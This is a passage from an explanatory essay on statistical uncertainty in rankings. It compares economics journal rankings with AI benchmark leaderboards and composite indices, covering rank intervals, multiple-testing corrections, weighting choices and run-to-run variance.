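Schneider's charge of circularity applies here too. NIST defines the wider population as questions similar to those in the benchmark, so the sample defines the population it is meant to represent. "Similar" could mean the same subject, the same format or the same difficulty. Even difficulty is hard to specify. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, so a new version with more chemistry would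 probably lower their scores. The usual interval does not account for a change in the mix of subjects.

Schneider quotes the statistician David Freedman's view that the standard error of a non-random sample is at best a minimum estimate of the error. It is sensible to read the margin of error on a benchmark score the same way, as the amount the score could vary if random sampling were the only source of error.

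But the population behind a benchmark is less imaginary than a replayed career, because the makers can write more questions to the same instructions and see whether the scores hold up. If Gray Swan wrote another 25 scenarios and Neon cheated in 60% of the runs, the two sets couldn't be random samples from the same population. A journal will also publish more papers, but the editors and topics may be different, and it can't publish its 2023 and 2024 volumes again.

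## From uncertain scores to uncertain ranks

Two models' scores can be equally precise while one model's rank is much less certain, because rank also depends on how close the rivals' scores are. Suppose a model scores 80% with a margin of error of 2 points. If its nearest rivals score 70% and 90%, its rank is hardly in doubt. If twenty rivals score between 79% and 81%, it could be in any of 21 places.

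The statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter discussed this problem for institutions such as schools and hospitals in *League tables and their limitations* (1996). They suggested using the bootstrap to measure how uncertain a rank is. The bootstrap resamples the data and redraws the ranking many times, and the middle 95% of a competitor's positions is its rank interval. According to König and colleagues, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter didn't use the bootstrap in that paper, but it became a common choice for rankings because it is simple. A safer method starts by comparing every pair of competitors.

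### A rank interval for five models

Suppose five invented models answer the same 400 questions and score 88%, 83%, 82%, 81% and 75%. A paired comparison gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for the difference between any two of them. Each difference then has a p-value, which is the probability of a lead at least that large if the two models were equally good:

| | Better than B | Better than C | Better than D | Better than E |
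|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (88%)** | 0.015 | 0.0045 | 0.0012 | below 0.0001 |
| **B (83%)** | | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.0003 |
| **C (82%)** | | | 0.33 | 0.0012 |
| **D (81%)** | | | | 0.0045 |

Accepting every p-value below 0.05 would be a mistake, because twenty independent tests of equally good models would find at least one false difference 64% of the time. A leaderboard with 100 models has 4,950 pairs to compare.

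Sture Holm published a correction for this in 1979. To find out which of A's four rivals are worse than A, his method sorts the four p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit. With an allowed error rate of 2.5%, the limit is 0.025/4, or 0.00625, for the first p-value, 0.025/3 for the second, 0.025/2 for the third and 0.025 for the last. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its limit. The limit can rise because each pair settled correctly leaves one fewer chance of a false result.

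All four of A's leads pass. The older Bonferroni correction uses the strictest limit, 0.00625, for every test, so A's lead over B would have failed.

The same procedure, with another 2.5%, determines which rivals are better than A. The two counts give the ends of the rank interval:

$$\text{best possible rank} = 1 + \text{number of rivals shown to be better}$$

$$\text{worst possible rank} = \text{number of models} - \text{number of rivals shown to be worse}$$

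For C, only A is shown to be better and only E is shown to be worse, so C's rank is between 2 and 4. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated the possible ranks in their MMLU study this way. These are the results for all five models, with a stricter version in the last column:

| Model | Shown to be better | Shown to be worse | Rank interval | Rank interval, all five at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1–3 |
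| B | 0 | 1 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2–4 | 2–5 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4–5 |

### One model's rank or everyone's

A's interval contains only first place, yet B's also includes first place. Both intervals depend on the p-value for A's lead over B, which is 0.015. This is the largest of the p-values for A's four leads, so its limit there is 0.025 and it passes. It is also the smallest p-value in the four tests of whether a rival is better than B, where its limit is 0.00625 and it fails.

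This can happen because each interval is guaranteed separately. For any one model chosen in advance, the interval contains the true rank at least 95% of the time, which statisticians call marginal coverage. On a leaderboard with 100 models, as many as five intervals could be wrong on average.

Simultaneous coverage means that all the intervals are correct together at least 95% of the time. For the five models, this requires one Holm correction over all 20 directional tests (is A better than B, is B better than A, and so on), starting from a limit of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Only four results remain significant: A is better than D, and A, B and C are each better than E. The last column of the table shows the resulting intervals. A could now be as low as third, although its score is 5 points above B's.

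In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) recommend marginal coverage for questions about a particular model, such as whether it is in the top three, and simultaneous coverage for decisions that depend on the order of several models. Someone who looks up whichever model is first also needs simultaneous coverage, because they used the results to choose the model.

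### The ranks of 319 economics journals

König and colleagues calculated rank intervals for journals, but with a different kind of impact factor. A recursive impact factor gives more weight to citations from journals that are themselves highly cited, much as Google's PageRank does for links. The score $v_i$ of journal $i$ is proportional to

$$\sum_j \frac{C_{ij}/A_i}{C_j/A_j}\, v_j$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the number of citations from journal $j$ to journal $i$, $C_j$ is the total number of citations that $j$ gives, and $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the numbers of articles in the two journals. The top of the fraction is the average number of citations that an article in $i$ gets from $j$. The bottom adjusts for how many references $j$'s articles usually have. Since every score depends on the others, a computer starts with ordinary averages and repeats the calculation until the scores settle, which took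 about 20 rounds.

König and his co-authors used 2019 citations to articles from the previous five years. They resampled each journal's articles 1,000 times and recalculated every score and rank each time.

The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* ranked first in at least 95% of the draws, with a score twice that of the journal in second place. It was the only journal whose rank interval covered a single place. The other four members of economists' traditional "Top 5" and the *Journal of Finance* stayed within the top six.

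Further down the list, similar uncertainty in the score produced much more uncertainty in the rank. The *Journal of Labor Economics*, in 8th place, and *World Development*, in 102nd, both had standard errors of about 12% of their scores, but the bootstrap interval ran from 7th to 15th for the first and from 87th to 119th for the second. Scores are much closer together in the middle of the list, so an error of the same relative size moves a journal past more of the others.

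The intervals narrowed again at the bottom, partly because a journal in last place can't fall any further however much its score drops. The interval for the *Korean Economic Review*, which ranked last, reached no higher than 316th.

The bootstrap intervals were 53 places wide on average, and most of the apparent differences between journals were insignificant. The results for ordinary impact factors are probably similar. For the *American Economic Review*, the upper end of the interval for the recursive score was 23% above the lower end, and Stern had found a difference of 19% for the ordinary impact factor.

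Five transport journals had actual ranks better than any in their bootstrap intervals. One of them ranked 81st, with an interval from 86th to 117th. These journals cite each other heavily, and their most cited article had 31 citations, 29 of them from the same five journals. The mismatch is probably because the whole group's scores fall when a redraw leaves that article out.

### Why ties defeat the bootstrap

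Bootstrap intervals for ranks are too narrow when competitors are tied or nearly tied. If ten models are equally good, no order among them is more correct than any other, so a valid interval for each model should include all ten places. But if one of them happens to score a standard error below the average, the bootstrap redraws from that model's observed answers, so its redrawn scores are usually low too. It then rarely comes first, and its interval will probably leave out first place.

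A pairwise test assumes that two models are equal unless there is strong evidence that they differ. Such tests will usually find no significant differences among the ten models, in which case every rank interval will run from 1 to 10.

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini compared the two methods on simulated scores for 10 or 30 models. When no models were tied, both methods' intervals covered the true rank at least 98% of the time. With ties, intervals from pairwise tests with Holm's correction still covered it 98% of the time, but bootstrap intervals covered it only 66% of the time.

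The 66% may make the bootstrap look worse than it is for a casual reader's purposes, because an interval counts as a miss unless it includes every place that the tied models share. If 30 models are tied, an interval from 2nd to 30th is a miss. In simulations with 30 models and 200 results for each, the 95% bootstrap intervals spanned about 25% of the possible ranks when there were ties, and the pairwise intervals spanned about 32%. The pairwise intervals were only modestly wider, but they raised coverage from about 57% to 99%, so many of the bootstrap's misses were probably by only a few places. Those places may still matter to someone who wants to know whether a model could be first.

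### What Mogstad's method adds

In *Statistical Uncertainty in the Ranking of Journals and Universities*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2022) also count how many rivals are shown to be better and how many worse. To account for the number of comparisons, they use the bootstrap to measure how the comparisons vary together, whereas Holm's correction is designed to work however the comparisons are related.

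König and colleagues applied the method to each journal in these steps:

1. For each of the 1,000 draws, compare the journal's lead or deficit against each of its 318 rivals with the average over all draws, and measure the deviation in standard errors.
2. Keep only the largest of the 318 deviations from each draw.
3. Find the value that 95% of these largest deviations don't exceed, and use it in place of 1.96 to calculate an interval for every difference.
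4. Count the rivals whose intervals lie entirely on one side of zero.

For 318 independent comparisons with bell-shaped errors, the value in step 3 would be about 3.8, so a difference would have to be nearly twice as large as in a single test to count as significant. The resulting rank interval contains the true rank at least 95% of the time, even with ties.

The intervals are much wider than the bootstrap's:

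| Journal | Observed rank | Bootstrap interval | Mogstad interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quarterly Journal of Economics* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *American Economic Review* | 5 | 3–6 | 2–7 |
| *Journal of Labor Economics* | 8 | 7–15 | 5–22 |
| *Economic Development and Cultural Change* | 39 | 27–75 | 20–319 |
| *World Development* | 102 | 87–119 | 40–193 |
| *Annals of Economics and Finance* | 189 | 96–311 | 53–319 |
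| *Korean Economic Review* | 319 | 316–319 | 92–319 |

Their average width was about 194 of the 319 places, and they have only marginal coverage. Simultaneous intervals would be wider still.

König and his co-authors think that the bootstrap intervals are too narrow and that the Mogstad intervals may be too wide. For example, the Mogstad interval for *Economic Development and Cultural Change* extends to last place, which the journal could hold only if all 280 journals ranked below it were really better. The method can't rule out that any one of them is better, so it allows for all of them being better at once. A third method, which counts a near-tie as part of a place instead of a whole one and then widens the interval, gave an average width of 98 places. Even with the narrowest intervals, a typical mid-ranking journal could be about 25 places higher or lower.

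### Overlapping intervals on AI leaderboards

Arena calculates a model's "rank spread" by checking which models' score intervals overlap. Neuhof and Benjamini used a public set of Arena votes to recalculate the spreads of 45 models with Holm's correction. The spread stayed the same for about half of the models and widened for the others. Claude Sonnet 4, in 32nd place, went from a spread of 27–32 to 25–35.

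The results are similar because the overlap check makes two errors that partly cancel. It is too strict about each pair, and it does not correct for the number of pairs. If two scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the scores differ by 2.77 standard errors of the difference, while a single test requires 1.96. This extra strictness is roughly equivalent to a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, which is more than enough for a list of five models but too little for a list of 45. The overlap check is even stricter on a benchmark where all the models answer the same items, because it ignores the pairing.

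The same caution applies to MÖVE, a benchmark for the German public sector from Bundesdruckerei, the federal government's printing company. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 models on three kinds of office work in German. They calculated 95% intervals and counted how many models had intervals that overlapped with the leader's:

| Task | Range of scores | Typical interval width | Models in the top tier, including the leader | Neighbouring pairs that differ clearly |
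|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.46–0.78 | 0.015 | 1 | 7 of 38 |
| Question answering | 0.49–0.70 | 0.028 | 16 | 2 of 38 |
| Topic extraction | 0.33–0.67 | 0.037 | 7 | 1 of 38 |
| Overall | 0.43–0.70 | 0.016 | 10 | 6 of 38 |

The top tier for question answering is larger than the one for topic extraction, although its intervals are narrower, because more models score close to the leader. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that an agency choosing among the 16 models could decide by energy use or transparency without giving up quality. That is reasonable advice, but overlapping intervals don't prove that the models are equally good, and paired tests might have separated some of them from the leader.

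These intervals also don't account for the choice of grader. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, graded many of the answers and also came first overall. A check found no significant sign that it favoured its own answers. But when three models graded the same answers, the grades varied two to four times as much as when one model graded them repeatedly. Another grader might therefore produce a different order.

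### Ranks for different kinds of prompt

A single rank can also hide real differences between tasks. Avelar Menendez and colleagues used the Arena votes to rank ten models separately for ten kinds of prompt, such as code, maths and creative writing. They assumed that the probability of a voter preferring model $j$ to model $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{\theta_j(x)}}{e^{\theta_j(x)} + e^{\theta_i(x)}}$$

where $\theta_j(x)$ is $j$'s strength on prompts with features $x$. Two models with equal strength each win half of the time. Each model's strength is a general level plus an adjustment for each feature of the prompt, and the rank intervals come from comparing strengths in pairs.

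Most of the intervals were wide. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on problem solving, but its interval ran from 1st to 8th. Grok-4 was the main exception. Its interval included only 1st place on prompts with very specific requirements, but ran from 6th to 10th on problem solving. Crowded scores alone don't explain a difference that large.

These ranks still call for some caution. The intervals are marginal, and there are 100 of them (ten models on ten kinds of prompt), so up to five could be wrong on average. The ranks also describe prompts with only one label, while real prompts often have several.

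### Checking the ranking before the test is over

Evaluators often look at a leaderboard while results are still arriving, and stop when the order seems clear. Each look is another chance for a false result. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions, with 200 looks at the results. Standard rank intervals with Holm's correction produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of the runs, depending on the test, instead of the intended 5%. With a single look planned in advance, the error rate was below 4%.

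Their solution treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. To test whether model A is better than model B, the gambler starts with $1 and bets a quarter of the current total on A at every question. The total grows by a quarter if only A is right, shrinks by a quarter if only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. After 14 wins and no losses, the gambler has $1.25^{14}$, or about $23.

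If A isn't really better, the bets are fair at best and the total can't grow on average. The probability that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however many questions there are, so an evaluator can check after every question and stop at any time. The actual method averages the totals of gamblers who bet different fractions, because the best fraction depends on how far apart the models are.

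To get ranks, the method begins with every possible order of the models, including ties. There are 13 orders for three models and 545,835 for eight. It drops an order once the gamblers betting against it hold an average of $20, and claims only what is true in every remaining order. With more models it uses shortcuts. In the simulation with six equal models, it made a false claim in 1.6% of the runs.

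Khosravi and Huo then applied the method to past results for 395 language models on six benchmarks, revealing the questions in random order. The table shows the share of pairs whose order the method had settled halfway through and at the end:

| Benchmark | Top 20 models, halfway | All 395 models, halfway | Top 20 models, end | All 395 models, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 86% | 99% | 99.6% |
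| HellaSwag | 49% | 77% | 96% | 99.2% |
| GSM8K | 22% | 78% | 96% | 98.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 17% | 55% | 82% | 97.0% |
| WinoGrande | 2% | 26% | 85% | 95.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0% | 48% | 82% | 97.0% |

The best models are the hardest to put in order because their scores are the closest together. Models further down the list are much easier to rule out of the top three. Identifying the top three among 395 models took only 6.2% of the answers that a full MMLU test would have needed, because testing could stop early for most models.

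The high percentages at the end refer to benchmark accuracy. In these tests, the "true" order is the order on the complete benchmark, so little uncertainty remains once nearly all of the questions have been included. If the questions are meant to represent a wider population, the method needs a different setting, and the order of many close pairs would probably remain uncertain.

Journals hardly have this problem, because Clarivate calculates impact factors only once a year.

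### Why the top score tends to be too high

The model in first place usually got there through both ability and luck. Suppose five models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each answers its own set of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the highest of the five will be 84.7% on average. Each score is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest one after seeing them all biases the result upward. The effect is smaller when the models answer the same questions, because some of the luck is common to all of them.

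The top of a journal ranking has the same bias, and *Acta Crystallographica A* was an extreme case. But a journal publishes each volume only once, whereas an AI developer can make many versions of a model, test them all and publish only the best result.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued that this had distorted Arena's rankings. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena disputed the paper's simulations and replied that every developer could test variants before release.

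How much such testing inflates a score depends on how much the variants differ in quality. Suppose each of the 27 variants' scores has a margin of error of ±13 points, like that of Arena's leader in late 2026. If the variants are all equally good, the best score will be about 13 points too high on average, which is most of the 17-point gap between first and third place in the same table.

If the variants' true strengths vary as much as the errors do, the best score will be about 19 points above the average variant. About half of that gap comes from finding a better model, and the other half is luck. Equal access to private testing doesn't remove the part due to luck, and it helps developers with many variants more than those with one.

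A simultaneous rank interval accounts for readers singling out the top model on the list, but it can't account for the unlisted variants a developer tested before choosing which one to release. Arena could remove the resulting bias by scoring the released model only on votes cast after that choice.

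## Combining several benchmarks into one index

Every paper counts equally in an impact factor, so Clarivate has no weights to choose. But anyone building a composite index has to decide which benchmarks to include and how much each one counts. Those decisions can change the models' ranking even if every score is exact.

Suppose two models take three benchmarks:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Index with equal weights | Index with weights of 50%, 25% and 25% |
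|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90 | 60 | 50 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| **B** | 80 | 66 | 56 | 67.3 | 70.5 |

B leads with equal weights, and A leads when benchmark 1 counts for half. If benchmark 1 has weight $w$, A's lead is

$$10w - 6(1-w) = 16w - 6$$

so A is ahead whenever that weight is above 37.5%. More questions or more runs wouldn't settle which model is better overall, because that depends on how much the skill in benchmark 1 matters to the user. Weights can reverse the order of two models only if each model is better on at least one benchmark.

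### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The version from November 2026, 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis lists these weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Items | Runs per item | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across several business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
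| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks on a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks on a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (10%) and not guessing (5%) | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

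The effect of a single question on the index varies widely between benchmarks. Solving one more CritPt problem in every run adds 0.25 points to a model's index, as much as the accuracy credit for 75 Omniscience questions.

Some of the weighting is less visible because it comes from how scores are rescaled. Artificial Analysis gives AA-Briefcase an official weight of 15% and rescales its Elo rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that to 1.5 points without changing the official weight.

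A benchmark also affects the ranking only to the extent that the models' scores on it differ. If all the leading models score between 95% and 96% on a benchmark with a weight of 10%, it can't separate them by more than 0.1 points in the index. The hard subset of CritPt avoids this by leaving out the 30 problems, out of 70, that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts.

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the index in 2026. The January version replaced three benchmarks, including AIME 2025, with three others. Aigazine reported that under the old version, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tied for first with 73 points and Claude Opus 4.5 had 70. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the new version had GPT-5.2 first with 50, Claude Opus 4.5 second with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro third with 48. Claude overtook Gemini because the tests changed, but the gaps are so small that the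 swap could as easily reflect luck on the new questions as a real difference in skills.

Scores from different versions aren't comparable either. Claude Fable 5 had 60 points in June and 50 in September. Even maintenance can change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade three of the benchmarks and updated a fourth benchmark. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. That is more than the two points that separated the joint leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, from third place when Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3 in September.

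Someone choosing a model for a particular job may want different weights. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, with weights based on how often each kind of task comes up in that field. AA-Briefcase counts for 30% of the finance and accounting index, twice its weight in the general index.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

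Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026, according to its *Overview*. Few models have been tested on all of them, so a plain average would favor models tested on the easy ones. Epoch uses item response theory instead of a plain average or weights set by hand. Educational testers developed the theory to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also funded the paper.

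Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability (its ECI) and $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope $\alpha$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the recorded scores. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

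WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A given difference in ARC-AGI scores corresponds to a much smaller difference in capability than the same difference in WeirdML scores.

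The slopes act as hidden weights. For a model near the 50% mark, one ECI point adds 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. If the two benchmarks were equally noisy, the ARC-AGI score would count about seven times as much as the WeirdML score in the estimate of that model's capability (the squared ratio of the slopes, (0.21/0.08)²). A benchmark's influence shrinks as the model's score on it approaches 0 or 100%.

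Epoch AI still has to choose the benchmarks, and it looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. It leaves out any with Elo-style scores because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. It warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI has separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model can score 160 for maths and 155 overall.

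Every ECI comes with a 90% credible interval, except those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. These two have none because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. One of Epoch's analyses of progress lists OpenAI's o1 at 142.67, with an interval from 140.92 to 143.72, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.63, with an interval from 142.62 to 147.29 (Epoch AI). A 95% interval would be roughly a fifth wider. A model qualifies for the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

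The interval reflects more than chance in the selection of questions. Epoch estimates how far scores on each benchmark typically fall from the curve, and some of those deviations occur because models are unusually good or bad at particular skills. But the calculation treats deviations on different benchmarks as independent. A model that is unusually good at coding will probably beat its expected score on several coding benchmarks at once, which makes its interval too narrow, as happens when clustered test questions are treated as independent.

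### How error combines

For a weighted average of independent benchmarks, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{index}} = \sqrt{w_1^2\,\text{SE}_1^2 + w_2^2\,\text{SE}_2^2 + \dots}$$

Suppose an index gives equal weight to three benchmarks, and a model scores 80% on each:

| Items | Standard error (points) | Share of the index's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 22.1% |
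| 30 | 7.3 | 73.5% |

The index has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is larger than that of the largest benchmark. Nearly three quarters of the index's variance comes from the 30-item test. Adding 30 questions to that test would reduce the index's standard error to 2.3 points, while adding 500 questions to the largest benchmark would barely change it.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the Artificial Analysis index, which the firm announces in whole numbers with no margin of error. The estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase because an Elo rating isn't a share of right answers. If a model scored 50% on each of the other eight benchmarks, the score at which the standard error is largest, they would give the index a standard error of about 1.5 points, or a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. Four of them (FrontierCode, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench tests) have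 only 308 of the 5,065 items but would account for 95% of the resulting variance.

That margin is for generalized accuracy. The margin on one model's lead over another would be narrower if the two were compared question by question, but even a two-point lead could easily be due to the choice of questions.

Averaging benchmarks still reduces sampling error. If a model scored 80% on each of nine benchmarks with 100 items each, the standard error would be 4.0 points for each benchmark and 1.3 points for their equally weighted average. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single benchmark that is faulty or that a developer has specifically trained for.

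The other argument for an index is that people need a summary. Few buyers could weigh up nine separate scores, let alone 41, and AI developers mostly highlight benchmarks that no other developer uses. Artificial Analysis accepts that its index may not suit every use, but is confident that no other metric summarizes results more usefully for comparing models. Epoch's index also lets people compare models released years apart, when the old benchmarks are too easy for the newer model and the older model was never tested on the new ones. These are good reasons to publish an average, as long as the separate scores are published with it.

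### A range for the next task

An average over many tasks doesn't show how a model is likely to rank on a new task. Neuhof and Benjamini estimate this by using pairwise tests to calculate a rank interval for each model on each task, then merging the intervals.

Suppose a model's rank intervals on seven tasks are 1–3, 2–4, 2–5, 3–5, 3–6, 4–7 and 8–10. In order, its best possible ranks are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, and its worst possible ranks are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 10. With an allowed error of 50%, the method takes the second number in the first list and the second-last in the other, which gives a range of 2 to 7. For $N$ tasks and an allowed error of $\alpha$, the positions in the two lists are

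$$\left\lfloor (N+1)\frac{\alpha}{2} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lceil (N+1)\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right) \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and rounding up.

If an eighth task comes from the same source as the first seven, the model's best possible rank on it is equally likely to take any of the eight places when the best possible ranks are sorted. The chance that it is better than the second-best of the earlier seven is therefore at most 2/8, or 25%. The chance that the model's worst possible rank on the new task is worse than the second-worst of the earlier seven is also at most 25%. Adding 5% for the chance that the new task's own interval is wrong gives a total of at most 55%, so the range is guaranteed to contain the model's true rank on the new task at least 45% of the time.

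Neuhof and Benjamini used these settings to compare 44 models on 51 datasets from TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data. They treated each dataset as a task. TabArena ranks models by Elo, with intervals that describe average performance. One version of k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that predicts from the most similar past cases, had a higher Elo than five other models. But the merged ranges placed every version of it at the bottom for a new dataset.

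Two of the best models, CatBoost and RealMLP, had identical ranges for different reasons. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most datasets, while RealMLP's was precise on some and uncertain on others. RealMLP's intervals were narrower on datasets that required predicting a number, and Neuhof and Benjamini infer that it would probably beat CatBoost on a new dataset of that kind. But a narrower interval means only that the rank is more certain, and a model can have a narrow interval around a poor rank.

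A 45% guarantee is weak, although in their simulations the ranges contained the true rank on new tasks 69% to 99% of the time. On TabArena, a 90% guarantee would require a range from the model's best possible rank on any of the 51 datasets to its worst. With only nine benchmarks, as in the Artificial Analysis index, even the range from best to worst would have only a 75% guarantee.

More tasks would allow a stronger guarantee but wouldn't necessarily narrow the range. In one simulation with 30 models, the range covered 30% of the possible ranks with 20 tasks and 29% with 60, while the standard error of an average would have shrunk by about 40%. The range hardly changes because it describes how much a model's rank varies from task to task, and that variation doesn't go away with more data.

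The guarantee depends on new tasks coming from the same distribution as the old ones. Neuhof and Benjamini simulated this with MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, by setting aside ten subjects at random and calculating ranges from the other 47. For every model, the ranges held for at least 45% of the subjects set aside, as guaranteed.

The makers of AI indices usually add a benchmark because the old ones are becoming too easy for the leading models, so the choice isn't random. The next benchmark will probably be harder than its predecessors and may test different skills, and the guarantee wouldn't apply to a model's rank on it. The method is better suited to a company that keeps using the same models on similar tables of customer data.

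## Rerunning models and writing new questions

Anyone who doubts the order of models on a leaderboard can test them again, with the same questions or new ones, but nobody can retest a journal's 2023 and 2024 papers in either way.

This difference is easy to miss because people use the word "resampling" for three procedures. The bootstrap draws repeatedly from existing results, so it works for a journal's papers as well as for test answers. The other two procedures produce new data. A rerun gives the same model the same item again and records a new answer, while fresh items are new questions written to the same specification as the originals.

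### What more runs can achieve

The variance of a score has a within-item part, from inconsistent answers to the same item, and a between-item part, from some items being harder for the model than others. If a model answers each of $n$ items $K$ times, Miller gives the variance of its average score as

$$\frac{\text{between-item variance} + \dfrac{\text{within-item variance}}{K}}{n}$$

The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

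Suppose a model averages 80%, with a between-item variance of 0.10 and a within-item variance of 0.06. These are its standard errors in percentage points:

| Items | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The standard error can fall below 3.2 points only if the test has more than 100 items. One run of 200 items gives a smaller standard error than ten runs of the same 100 items, and it takes 200 answers instead of 1,000. For a fixed number of answers, the standard error is smallest when each answer is to a different item. Reruns are still popular because they need only computing time, while somebody has to write and check every new item.

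These figures are for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the between-item part drops out.

Miller also works out how quickly the benefit of reruns fades for a model whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, while unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds.

Miller advises evaluators against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to make its answers more consistent. Suppose the same model is answering true-or-false questions. At a temperature of zero it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right on every run and the other half wrong. This removes the within-item variance but triples the between-item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is no more precise than before, and reruns no longer improve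 precision.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern in real results from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the variation in the difference between two models came from inconsistent answers, while at 0.2 most came from differences between questions. The total variation was about the same at both temperatures.

### How much scores vary between runs

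Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models 20 times each on three maths tests. They reported standard deviations between runs of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and another contest with 40. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs, because the standard deviation for 30 independent answers shouldn't be much above 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points. In the paper's main table, which averages ten runs, the standard deviations for AIME are mostly between 2 and 8 points.

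One of the models, DeepSeek's small R1-Distill 1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. This implies a within-item variance of 30 × 0.048², or about 0.07, out of a total of 0.287 × 0.713, or about 0.20. A single run therefore has a standard error of 8.3 points as an estimate of generalized accuracy. Ten runs would reduce that error to 6.9 points, and unlimited runs to 6.7. For benchmark accuracy, ten runs reduce the standard error much more, from 4.8 points to 1.5.

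Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They also retested several training methods whose developers had reported improvements over R1-Distill. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on maths tests including AIME, but Hochlehnert's team found no significant gain. DeepScaleR's improvement held up, with a score of 37.0% on AIME 2024.

Some of the variation comes from the hardware and software used to run the test rather than from chance in the model's answers. One model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters with different hardware. Another model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another, though part of that gap could be chance because each program was run only three times. Repeating the test on one machine with one program would not reveal such differences.

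Evaluators who run a model many times still have to calculate the interval correctly. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing their intervals only on differences between runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses 50 answers to every problem from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a third contest, but avoids this mistake by treating the problems as the units in its uncertainty estimates.

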